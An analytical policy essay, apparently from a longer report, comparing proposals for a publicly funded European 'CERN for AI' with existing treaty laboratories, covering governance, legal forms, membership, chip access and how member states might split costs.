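Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said in Copenhagen that RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. She imagined a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome who could all use the same large-scale AI.

The European Commission argues in its strategy that Europe already has good researchers and data, but that both are scattered and researchers cannot easily get computing power. National governments provide about 90 per cent of public research money in the EU, so the Commission can achieve little unless they coordinate their spending. A network can also start small, add partners later and use the supercomputers that the EU is already upgrading for AI.

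This is a good argument if the goal is to help scientists with their existing work, because one central machine would not suit every field. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association, who complained that RAISE could be "anything to anybody", also observed that some fields mainly need better data while others need computing power or staff.

The argument is weaker if the goal is to build advanced models. The Centre for Future Generations believes that a network could support academic research, but training a leading general-purpose model takes a permanent team working closely together. It wants the Commission to choose between helping academics, funding risky inventions through a fast-moving agency and building a frontier laboratory, and warns that trying all three could undercut each. A laboratory that trained only models for specific scientific fields might avoid much of this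 problem.

### RAISE against CAIRNE's six attributes

Hoos and Irgens wrote their list of six attributes on behalf of CAIRNE, partly to show that the Commission had not built a CERN for AI. They are hardly neutral, but the list is still a useful test of RAISE's progress.

Unlike a CERN-style laboratory, RAISE has no founding treaty. It depends on EU spending programmes, so it could shrink or disappear when they change. To leave CERN, a government would have to withdraw formally from an international agreement.

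CAIRNE also wants independence from industry, from individual states and from bodies such as the Commission. RAISE has very little independence, because the Commission designs and funds it and intends to give companies a place in its governance. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the drug company Sanofi were among the first to pledge support in Dublin, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). They can contribute computing power, software licences or access to AI models.

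The same week, Google offered up to 200 European researchers access to its advanced models and $3 million in computing, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). The sum is small, but researchers who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch later. The Commission had warned about this kind of lock-in a year earlier, when it explained why scientists needed public computers.

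RAISE does a little better on governance. Scientific and political delegates sit together on CERN's council, whereas RAISE will involve scientists and governments separately. Academics will sit on a board that can only give advice, while governments will coordinate through the European Research Area, the EU's forum for aligning national research policies. The Centre for Future Generations expects important decisions to need the support of at least 14 member states.

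RAISE lacks CERN's stable, long-term funding. The Slovenian government's slides for applicants, *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, answer the question of follow-up funding with "Not at present". A place in the 2028–2034 budget would give RAISE seven years of support, better than a pilot but still short for an institution that hopes to attract permanent staff.

RAISE is also not concentrated in one place, and the Commission never intended it to be. This is less of a weakness than CAIRNE suggests, because EMBL is a multinational laboratory and it too has several sites.

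RAISE does well on the remaining attribute, the movement of scientists between the laboratory and their home countries. Its networks must arrange exchanges, summer schools and jointly supervised fellowships, and the doctoral programme will train students across Europe. But participants will move between existing institutes, so they won't all meet at a hub as visitors to CERN do.

Ownership is another important difference, though it isn't on CAIRNE's list. Under Horizon Europe, the institutions that receive a grant own what they produce with it. For the network that studies AI, CORDIS's *Apply AI* says that for up to four years after the project ends, the EU can object if an institution wants to transfer its results or license them exclusively. That could stop a company from quietly buying a promising model, but it doesn't give the member states ownership of one.

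### Treaty organisations that already work on scientific AI

#### EMBL and the AlphaFold database

EMBL supplied some of the data behind AlphaFold and now publishes the model's predictions. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. EMBL's bioinformatics institute near Cambridge runs the archive's European branch. The Commission credits EMBL with providing AlphaFold's data, which slightly overstates its role, because the archive also has American and Japanese partners and laboratories worldwide contributed to it.

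In 2021 DeepMind and EMBL opened the AlphaFold database, which now holds more than 200 million predicted protein structures. DeepMind paid to develop the model and holds the copyright in the predictions. EMBL, which is funded by its member states, hosts them. Anyone can download and use the structures, even commercially, if they credit the source.

This arrangement has been very good for biologists, but it gave EMBL no control over what DeepMind did next. DeepMind decided who could use AlphaFold's successor, even though governments had paid for most of the experiments that made AlphaFold possible. When the company announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it did not release the code. Scientists protested, and six months later DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the weights for non-commercial work.

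#### CERN and Mistral

CERN's latest project involves a company from the start. On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral, a French AI company, announced a plan for a "Large Physics Model", which CERN calls the first foundation model for collider physics. They will train it on billions of simulated Large Hadron Collider proton collisions.

When protons collide, the detectors record electrical signals, and physicists have to work out which particles caused them. They now pass the data through a chain of specialised programs, each doing one part of the job. The new model would learn to do the whole job, look for unexpected signals and help assess designs for future detectors. Simulations make good training data because physicists know which particles they put in, so they can check every answer. But the model may learn quirks of the simulation that real collisions don't share.

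CERN has a practical reason to want this. It already stores about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of collider data, and expects the number of collisions to rise tenfold after an upgrade around 2030.

The model would fit the strict definition of science-only AI, but CERN and Mistral have not promised to keep it that way. They have no obvious reason to promise this, since people don't generally worry that a particle-physics model will manipulate its users.

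*CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two organisations have signed a statement of intent with no budget or timeline. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the partners want to develop AI that can "serve the whole physics community and be shared". They have not announced who will pay, who will own the weights or what licence they will use. CERN has a duty to publish, but Mistral is a business and might want to keep some of the work for its engineering customers.

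#### The weather centre's forecasting system

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has avoided these questions by building its own model. It is a treaty organisation based in Reading, England, and around 35 states support it. In February 2025 it began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its traditional forecasts.

Traditional forecasting systems solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AIFS instead learned from about four decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction to make the next one. At the launch, the centre reported that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. AIFS still needs the older system to combine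 observations from satellites and weather stations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, from which its forecast starts.

Member states pay for the centre according to their national income, and the EU's Copernicus programme funded the weather archive used to train AIFS. The centre owns the model and publishes the weights and forecasts under a licence that lets anyone, including businesses, use them if they give credit.

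AIFS is therefore the closest existing example of what a science-only laboratory might make. Many governments funded this domain model through a treaty organisation, and anyone can use it. It did not require a new treaty or tens of billions of euros. But the centre had an unusually good start, because weather services had been pooling their observations for decades and the archive was already in a consistent form. A laboratory for several sciences would first have to do much of the work of pooling and standardising data. The Commission's strategy describes Europe's scientific databases as fragmented, hard to combine and underused.

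## Would scientists gain anything that commercial AI does not give them?

Scientists can already rent AI good enough to help solve famous problems, so a public laboratory would have to offer something that companies don't sell. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the Université de Montréal, argued in September 2026 that it could. Some of his reasons hold up well, but most of what he wants doesn't require governments to train a model that rivals the companies' best. Training such a model is by far the most expensive part of his proposal.

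### A public system for researchers

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that the equations sometimes break down and give a fluid infinite speed, as Scientific American explained. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, produced the result. The agents ran on a model that the public cannot use.

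Nine days later, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) called for "publicly funded frontier AI systems for academic research". Researchers would get a free basic allowance, which they could use through a simple chat window or agents. Those with larger projects would apply for teams of agents and more computing power. The system would be AI for science only in the looser sense, because it would converse with its users.

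He thought Canada and the EU were well placed to start. Ursula von der Leyen had just proposed making Canada the EU's first "associate member", and Canada had committed C$2 billion over five years to its own AI computing. Six weeks later Canada joined EuroHPC, the European network of public supercomputers (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 AI chips. Canada may also add its own public supercomputer to the network.

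Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called this "a compute power no one can build alone", but individual American companies build more. Loupia (2026) observed in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe and Canada together still don't match the giant American computing centres. Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. The Canadian agreement also shares computers but not a model, so it supplies only part of what Koukoulopoulos asked for.

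### Private data and unpublished ideas

Koukoulopoulos first argues that research can involve sensitive, proprietary or even classified data, so scientists need strong confidentiality and someone to hold responsible for a breach. A hospital with patient records certainly needs both, but it could run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on its own computers. Mistral's business depends partly on customers who want to do this. A multinational laboratory would also be an awkward place for classified data, because its staff would come from many countries.

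Laboratories can sometimes train a model together without pooling their data. In federated learning, each computing centre trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the weights. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article presenting the bridge-powers blueprint, describes a federated learning project by France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol. The article is optimistic in taking the project as proof that worries about data need not be an obstacle, since the changes to the weights can reveal something about the records.

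His second argument concerns scientists' unpublished ideas. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on problems closely related to OpenAI's. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI staff whether their model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. They said it did not look up user data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

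OpenAI later said it had not accessed either mathematician's specific data. But it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches looked different once he could see the mathematicians' work. Popular AI noted that no evidence proves the model was trained on the private drafts (*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026).

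A mathematician named Thom had a similar complaint, apparently about an earlier OpenAI proof in algebra. He and a colleague in Dresden had worked on related problems in ChatGPT for months. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether its system could access them while working on the proof. OpenAI replied that this had not happened. Notebookcheck reported that Thom now considers the answer far too broad, because it dealt only with direct access.

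Nobody has shown that an idea leaked through a model in either case, but the disputes support Koukoulopoulos's narrower claim that even the possibility damages researchers' trust. Scientists cannot check what a company tells them, so they would gain from a public laboratory that let independent auditors inspect its training data and access logs.

Keeping drafts secret might be a smaller gain than it sounds. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what enterprise customers type, and that people with personal accounts can opt out, so a university can already buy some protection. A public laboratory wouldn't stop rumours either. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September because it had heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It had its proof about 88 hours after launching the first agents. If a rumour can lead a company to the right problem, secrecy may not help much.

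### Companies in a hurry

Koukoulopoulos also thinks companies have the wrong incentives. They gain from quick and spectacular results, while science also needs careful explanation, proper credit and people who understand the proof. His example is Julia Stadlmann, a young mathematician who worked for two years on gaps between prime numbers. Her result was the first improvement to a record in more than a decade, and AI-assisted efforts beat it within days.

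The Navier–Stokes dispute fits his description fairly well. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their own results hastily. OpenAI had offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about its result, but it would not include Alpöge, who works for a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher at the centre of the talks, denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone but raised questions about credit and open access to research tools.

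The proof was correct despite the hurry. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, in another 17 hours. But the hurry made the explanation worse, and the explanation probably matters more to Koukoulopoulos than to a company promoting a new model.

A public laboratory would face less commercial pressure, but scientists also compete with each other. If every number theorist had had free AI agents, one of them might have beaten Stadlmann's record just as quickly. Koukoulopoulos accepts that nobody should withhold stronger results, and he wants young researchers to have the same tools as everyone else. Equal access would help them compete but would not protect two years of work from a faster rival.

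### Unequal access to the strongest models

Koukoulopoulos's fourth argument seems to me the best of them in principle, and the hardest to act on.

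## How would governments run the laboratory, and which could join?

A public laboratory could share AI more fairly than companies do only if its member governments agreed on how to share it. At CERN, EMBL and ITER, governments settle such matters in a council of their delegates, which sets the budget and chooses the director-general. This suits an accelerator that takes a decade to build, but it would probably be too slow for a laboratory that has to buy new chips every few years. The most detailed alternative, from the Centre for Future Generations, would move faster but give member states little say over what each model learns, which a science-only laboratory would need to control.

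### How the councils vote

Each CERN member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. Under CERN's convention, ordinary matters need a simple majority of the states voting, and the annual budget needs two-thirds of them. Approving a new programme or appointing a director-general requires two-thirds of all member states, including any that are absent, which means 17 of the 25.

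EMBL uses the same system but gives some protection to the states that pay most. The *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012) requires the states that vote for the annual budget to also provide two-thirds of the money, unless all but one of the states voting are in favour. A few large contributors can therefore block a budget together, but none can do it alone.

ITER's rules reflect the rivalry between its members. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) gives each of the seven members up to four representatives on the council. If they can't reach consensus, they vote, with each member's vote weighted by its contribution. But they must agree unanimously on the total budget, the cost shares, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. The EU,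 as host, must also agree to any decision about safety or licensing. The group has stayed together despite the need for unanimity. Representatives of all seven members, including Russia and the United States, attended the council's 37th meeting in November 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *Governance*.

| | CERN | EMBL | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per state | One per state | Weighted by contribution |
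| Annual budget | Two-thirds of states voting | Two-thirds of states voting, who pay two-thirds of the budget or include all but one voter | Consensus, or a weighted vote |
| Raising an agreed spending limit | Two-thirds of all states, with no participant against | Unanimity of states voting | Unanimity |
| Choosing the director-general | Two-thirds of all states | Two-thirds of all states | Unanimity |
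| Admitting a state | Unanimity | Open to members of an older body, the European Molecular Biology Conference | Unanimity |
| Earliest notice to leave | Seven years after the treaty took effect | Six years after | Ten years after; never for the host |

In all three, governments can approve a year's spending much more easily than they can raise a limit they have already agreed on. Finance ministries like this, but it would be awkward for an AI laboratory. If its researchers found a method that worked but needed twice the compute, one reluctant government could delay the extra funding.

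An AI laboratory could also copy the rule in CERN's convention that lets members choose which programmes to join, as long as they take part in at least one of the basic ones. Members pay only for the programmes they join and generally vote only on those. A government could then fund models of alloys but stay out of models that design molecules if it thought those too dangerous.

### What the director-general can do

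CERN's director-general runs the laboratory and is its legal representative, but attends Council meetings without a vote. Under CERN's convention, the Council hires and dismisses staff on the director-general's recommendation, though it can delegate this power. EMBL's director-general appoints staff directly and needs the council's approval only for senior posts. A committee of scientists, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, advises EMBL's council on the research programme.

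ITER's director-general serves for five years, renewable once, and appoints most of the staff, but has to consider whether each member's share of posts is fair given its contribution. No appointment can last longer than five years at a time. These rules would put a laboratory at a disadvantage if it had to compete with AI companies for researchers.

### Joining and leaving

States that join CERN or EMBL late pay a special contribution towards equipment other members have already bought. At CERN, two-thirds of all members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations, and a state that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote.

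The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) slightly misreads CERN's rules when it says that members commit to pay for at least seven years, which it cites as a model of long-term funding. The seven-year period began when CERN's convention came into force in 1954 and ended in 1961. A member can now give notice in one year and leave at the end of the next, unless the Council has set a minimum period for a programme the member joined.

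An AI laboratory would need stricter exit terms than CERN's, because a country that left could keep a copy of every model whose weights it had received, while a country that leaves CERN loses the use of its accelerators. ITER's terms fit an AI laboratory better. A member that leaves must still pay its full share of the construction cost and keeps the rights it had already acquired.

### Four legal forms

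A new treaty gives member states the most control, but it is usually slow. CERN's founders signed an interim agreement in February 1952 and had their convention in force by September 1954. EMBL's future members approved the project in June 1972. They signed the agreement the following May, and Switzerland registered it with the United Nations in November 1974 (*Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1974). ITER took much longer. Its members signed their agreement six years after the EU issued its negotiating instructions in November 2000 (Council of the European Union, 2002).

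CFG rejects a treaty because of such delays. But work on CERN began before its convention took effect. An interim agreement created a planning council, under which scientists designed the machines and builders started on the site. Governments that wanted an AI treaty could do the same, and rent computers in the meantime.

CFG prefers a joint undertaking, a body that the EU creates to carry out part of its research programme, often with companies. The legal basis is Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012). Under Article 188, the Commission makes a proposal and EU ministers adopt it by qualified majority after consulting the European Parliament. No national parliament has to ratify the result.

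The Good Lobby, a non-profit group that CFG commissioned to compare the legal options, concluded that a joint undertaking would fit best. A joint undertaking can take public and private money, set its own salaries and share profits among its members. CFG adds that EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. EuroHPC did exist in law by November 2018, but the Commission managed it until September 2020, when EuroHPC gained control of its own budget.

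EuroHPC has also struggled to hire. In 2023 it recruited only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36. CFG blames unclear governance, but in the passage it quotes from the EU's auditors, EuroHPC attributes the problem to a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. A clearer division of powers would not solve either problem.

Countries outside the EU can belong to a joint undertaking, as Britain and Canada do in EuroHPC. The statutes of Fusion for Energy, which manages Europe's share of ITER under a separate nuclear treaty, also allow cooperating non-EU countries to become members (European Union, 2021). But only EU ministers can change the regulation that creates an Article 187 body. Canada might accept that for time on a supercomputer but be much less willing to do so for a laboratory that costs billions.

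A European research infrastructure consortium (ERIC) is a simpler EU form for shared scientific facilities. The European Union (2009) designed it for infrastructure that operates "on a non-economic basis". Any non-EU country can join if the existing members approve, but the European Union's *ERIC Regulation Amendment 2013* (2013) requires that EU states and countries associated with the EU's research programme together hold most of the votes. SHARE, a survey of ageing, became the first ERIC in March 2011, nearly two years after the regulation passed.

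The quickest option might be a cooperative agreement, which Stanford HAI recommended for its proposed institute, MAIRI. This is a funding contract in which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is more closely involved than it would be with a grant. NSF used such agreements to set up 18 national AI institutes in 2020 and 2021, and most were working by May 2022. However, each received at most $4 million a year, which would pay for only a small laboratory.

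In Stanford's plan, the host university would manage MAIRI day to day and report to NSF. Member governments would sit on a body that set broad priorities but could not approve or reject individual projects. The US government would pick the first foreign members, and Stanford recommends that it also choose the chair.

| Legal form | Time to create | Who controls it | Can non-EU states be full members? |
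|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | About two and a half years for CERN and EMBL; over six for ITER | A council of member states | Yes, on equal terms |
| EU joint undertaking | Ten months for EuroHPC, then nearly two years to full independence | A governing board, under a regulation that EU ministers can change | Yes, but with no vote on the regulation |
| ERIC | Under two years for the first one | An assembly of members | Yes, but EU and associated states keep the majority |
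| Stanford's cooperative agreement | Perhaps one to two years | A US university, NSF and a body of member governments | Yes, if the United States invites them |

CFG argues for a joint undertaking partly because it wants the laboratory to sell products and share the income. A laboratory that published scientific models would not need to do either, so an ERIC could suit it just as well. A few countries could reasonably start with an ERIC while governments negotiated a treaty.

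### A faster design

CFG's laboratory would build general-purpose models, but much of its design could serve a scientific one. A board would head the laboratory, with one political representative from each member country and perhaps a Commission delegate to break ties. CFG wants politicians on the board because AI is already political, and it fears that one that only looked neutral would invite covert influence.

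Votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve decisions to scale up or release important models. It would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and publish parts of its audits. It would also draft a plan for tightening the rules if AI reached certain levels of capability.
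- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on making models larger and releasing them. It would help to write the laboratory's safety and security rules, then audit whether staff followed them.

The laboratory would organise its research like ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives one technically strong person a problem and the money to work on it. CFG calls these people programme directors. A new director would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of outside experts, who would then advise the laboratory's leaders on whether to approve it. If they approved it, the director could award grants, set challenges and choose partners, usually for five to seven years. The leaders would need the board's permission to add layers of management above the directors.

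CFG would have permanent in-house teams, rather than scattered groups, scale up large models and do computer security research that could also help attackers. These teams would work mostly at a secure central facility. Full members would pay much more, vote and have access to this sensitive work, while partial members would get only models that run in the cloud and the less sensitive research.

This would be quicker than CERN's system, in which two-thirds of all member states must approve a new programme. But the evidence that the ARPA model works comes mainly from the United States, where the agency paid for the forerunner of the internet. Britain's version, ARIA, dates from 2023, and Germany's, SPRIND, gained comparable freedom only at the end of that year. CFG concedes that it is too early to judge either by its results.

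The plan is weaker on accountability. No outside body would formally oversee the board of politicians. That board could approve the release of a model against the experts' advice, since both expert boards mostly recommend and audit. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval, which could make its membership insular. The published audits would help, as long as the politicians couldn't decide which parts to publish. CFG protects the audits from the laboratory's managers but doesn't address interference by the politicians.

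A science-only laboratory would also need stricter control over training data than CFG proposes. CFG puts its strongest controls on scaling up and releasing models, because those are the risky steps for general-purpose AI. But restricting a model to science depends on the earlier choice of training data, which CFG would normally leave to the programme director. The laboratory could instead require the Scaling and Deployment Board to approve the data before each large training run. This would slow the work a little, but far less than asking every member government for approval.

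### One site or many

The advisers behind EDIRAS wanted to spread it across Europe. Nicole Grobert, their chair, said this would involve every part of the continent, and that an institute in a single place was outdated now that people work from home. Kimmo Koski, who ran Finland's national computing centre, told Science|Business (*EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'*, 2024) that expanding the existing supercomputers would be cheaper and better than starting again. He pointed out that most CERN scientists are based around the world. They still depend on machines in one place.

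Holger Hoos wanted a new central facility with supercomputers used only for AI. "I believe any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point," he said. A Commission source doubted that EU states could agree on where to put it, since AI is a sensitive subject.

Europe and Japan both wanted to host the ITER fusion reactor, and Europe won by making concessions to Japan. According to the European Commission, Europe promised to support a Japanese director-general, accepted a larger share of Japanese staff, and gave Japan responsibility for components worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost.

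Hoos is probably right that the people who build a model should work together, but their computers need not be in the same building or even the same country. EMBL has had both a headquarters and outstations from the start, and its council can add sites by a two-thirds vote. CFG would also have a central base, with computing centres and research groups in several countries, partly to give more governments a visible return on their funding.

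In June 2025 four treaty laboratories jointly offered to host parts of such a network: CERN, EMBL, ESO (which runs telescopes in Chile) and the Institut Laue-Langevin (a neutron research centre in Grenoble). Their paper, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), proposes a "limited set" of centres of excellence, some inside existing laboratories, and an AI Research Council to set the overall direction. The centres would share training and legal advice, and check whether AI was the best approach to a problem before building anything. They would use the EU's planned AI computing centres, with some capacity reserved for science.

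The four have an interest in this plan, because they would receive some of the centres. They do not explain who would sit on the council, how it would vote or what it would cost. But the plan would save a lot of time, since the laboratories already have staff, scientific data and governments used to paying for them. It also fits the laboratories' legal limits. CERN's convention, for example, confines it to nuclear research and closely related subjects, so it could build models of particle collisions but could hardly become a laboratory for every science.

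This kind of federation would be a good way to build domain models because the people who understand the data already work at these laboratories.

### Who could join, and who would sell them chips

A European laboratory would be the easiest to set up, because its members already share research programmes and courts. If it admitted only EU states, it would exclude London and Zurich, two of Europe's main centres of AI talent. With or without them, it would depend on American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 allies import advanced AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. Poland, Portugal, Austria and Switzerland were not among the 18. The rule could have given a European laboratory's members unequal access to chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

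Several proposals would admit like-minded countries from further away. CFG wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders, and suggests that later members might have to meet standards on democracy and human rights. An existing member would guide each applicant, as in a digital trade agreement that Singapore belongs to. The founders would keep a separate vote on important changes so that newcomers could not redirect the laboratory. Stanford lists nine possible partners for the United States, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, but warns that negotiating with too many at once would cause delays.

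Abecassis and colleagues' bridge powers, a similar group without the United States, would have some bargaining power over chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory used with them. This might discourage the United States from cutting off the laboratory's supply, but it would not give the members a replacement for Nvidia's chips. Including the United States, as Stanford suggests, would make the supply safer but the laboratory less independent.

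Opening membership to every country would bring in the most researchers, including those in China, which trains a large share of the world's AI specialists. It would also cause the most trouble over chips, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. If a laboratory in Geneva let Chinese companies use such chips remotely, they would get much of what the restrictions are meant to deny them, and the US government could respond by limiting what the laboratory could buy. Serving only universities might ease the problem, but American suppliers would probably want to be sure of the rules before delivering anything.

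A treaty would remove the problem only if the United States agreed to an exception. Both countries are members of ITER, but under its agreement nobody has to transfer technology in breach of national export controls. CERN's convention likewise lets a state withhold information for security reasons and apply its own immigration laws to visiting scientists.

CFG's tiers could partly solve this problem. Every country could help choose the research and could use the published models, while a smaller group ran the computers and handled anything with military uses. This would work best for subjects such as weather and astronomy, where the models need relatively few chips and governments already share much of the data. It would work badly for chemistry, because the members would first have to agree which models were safe to share.

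## How would the governments split the bill?

Treaty laboratories usually charge each member according to its national income. Under CERN's current scale of contributions, Germany would pay about €2.25 billion a year towards the general-purpose laboratory that CFG proposes, roughly eight times what it pays CERN. It would pay about €100 million a year towards a laboratory that built only domain models on an annual budget of €500 million. Governments could instead agree on fixed shares and pay mostly in equipment, as ITER's members do. They could also choose which programmes to fund and expect contracts in return, as members of the European Space Agency (ESA) do. None of these systems was designed for equipment that goes out of date within about four years.

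### Shares based on national income

CERN's convention bases each state's share on its net national income, averaged over the latest three years with statistics. This is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year, minus the wear on its buildings and machines. CERN also subtracts indirect taxes such as VAT and adds back subsidies. As CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017) explains, the staff convert each year's income into Swiss francs at that year's average exchange rate, take the average, and divide it by the total for all members:

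$$s_i = \frac{\bar{Y}_i}{\sum_j \bar{Y}_j}, \qquad \bar{Y}_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3} e_{i,t}\,Y_{i,t}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of state $i$, $Y_{i,t}$ its income in its own currency in year $t$, and $e_{i,t}$ the exchange rate. For the 2018 scale, the three years were 2013 to 2015. Germany's average income was 2,553 billion francs out of a total of 12,423 billion, so it paid 20.5 per cent.

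The averaging matters because exchange rates fluctuate. Germany's income rose in euros in 2015 but fell by almost 9 per cent in Swiss francs, because the euro had dropped. A scale based on that year alone would have moved part of the bill to Britain, whose currency had kept more of its value. CERN's Council revised the detailed arrangements in December 2025, but the convention still requires a three-year average of national income.

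The convention provides for a new scale every three years, though CERN now recalculates it annually. EMBL also uses a three-year average of national income, and its agreement fixes the scale for three years at a time. Its members' shares are much the same as CERN's. According to EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Germany paid 20.6 per cent of members' ordinary contributions, Britain 14.6, France 13.8 and Italy 10.3.

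Both laboratories can limit what one state pays. CERN originally capped each state's share of its basic programme at 25 per cent, but the amended convention lets the Council choose a ceiling for each programme. EMBL has no automatic ceiling, but its council can give relief to a state that would otherwise pay more than 30 per cent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 22 November 2013* (2013), which set up a research consortium for biobanks, caps any member's share at 25 per cent and divides the excess among the others according to GDP.

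None of these limits affects Germany, whose share is about 20 per cent. They would matter a great deal if the United States joined, because its economy is larger than those of all CERN's members combined. Under an uncapped scale, it would pay more than half the budget and would probably want more than half the control. A 25 per cent cap would avoid that, but the other members would have to pay three-quarters of the budget.

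### What the largest members would pay

CFG's €30–35 billion over three years comes to about €11 billion a year. The table divides that sum, and separately €500 million, among CERN's 25 members using the 2026 percentages in CERN's *Member States' Contributions*.

| State | Share in 2026 | Pays CERN now (million francs) | Would pay CFG's laboratory (€ million) | Would pay a domain-model laboratory (€ million) |
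|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | 252 | 2,249 | 102 |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | 186 | 1,658 | 75 |
| France | 12.96% | 160 | 1,426 | 65 |
| Italy | 9.64% | 119 | 1,060 | 48 |
| **These four** | **58.12%** | **716** | **6,393** | **291** |
| All 25 members | 100% | 1,232 | 11,000 | 500 |

If a franc is worth about €1.08, CFG's laboratory would cost each member a little over eight times its CERN contribution. The domain-model laboratory would cost each member less than two-fifths of its CERN contribution. CFG's membership would differ slightly from CERN's. The most important addition would be Canada, whose economy is a bit smaller than Italy's. Adding Canada would lower every other member's share by a little under a tenth.

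The assumed budget of €500 million a year would pay for a substantial institution. EMBL spent €358 million in 2025 on all its research, services and training. Germany's research ministry could plausibly find the country's €102 million share by postponing something else. It could hardly find €2.25 billion that way, so the decision would go to the finance minister and the head of government, who would want to know what the country was getting in return.

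The largest contributors might also want more than one vote. Germany pays CERN about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote. CERN gives large contributors slightly more say in its Finance Committee, where a recommendation on the scale of contributions needs the support of two-thirds of all members and of states that pay at least 51 per cent of contributions. The four largest contributors could therefore block a recommendation together. For a bill of €11 billion, CFG's plan to weight votes by investment looks hard to avoid.

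CFG expects money from the EU budget and private partners alongside direct payments from national treasuries, and countries that host computing centres could finance their own infrastructure. About €25 billion of the total is for data centres. If the hosts paid for all of those, the members would share only around €2.2 billion a year, including about €440 million from Germany, but a few hosts would then own almost all the infrastructure the laboratory ran on.

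### Fixed shares, paid in parts

ITER's members negotiated their shares. During construction, the EU pays five-elevenths of the cost, about 45 per cent, and the other six members pay one-eleventh each, about 9 per cent. India therefore pays as much as the United States, though its economy is far smaller. France, as host, covers a fifth of the EU's portion, or one-eleventh of the total, which is as much as China pays.

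The shares change once the reactor is running. The EU will then pay 34 per cent, the United States and Japan 13 per cent each, and China, India, Russia and South Korea 10 per cent each. The same percentages apply to the cost of decommissioning the reactor.

ITER's members pay about nine-tenths of their construction share in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member has an agency that hires domestic companies to make the parts. ITER gives every package of parts a fixed value in its own unit of account, which equals 1,000 US dollars at 1989 prices. A member earns credit as it completes agreed stages of the work, regardless of what its factories charged. A country with lower manufacturing costs can therefore earn the same credit for less money.

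This tends to raise the total cost, but governments like it because the money stays at home and their companies learn to build fusion equipment. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* adds that the contribution also has the advantage of not depending on the value of a member's currency, so a country that owes a magnet still owes one magnet if its currency collapses.

An AI laboratory could copy the fixed shares fairly easily, but the change between construction and operation would be harder to copy because an AI laboratory never finishes buying equipment.

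### Optional programmes and fair return

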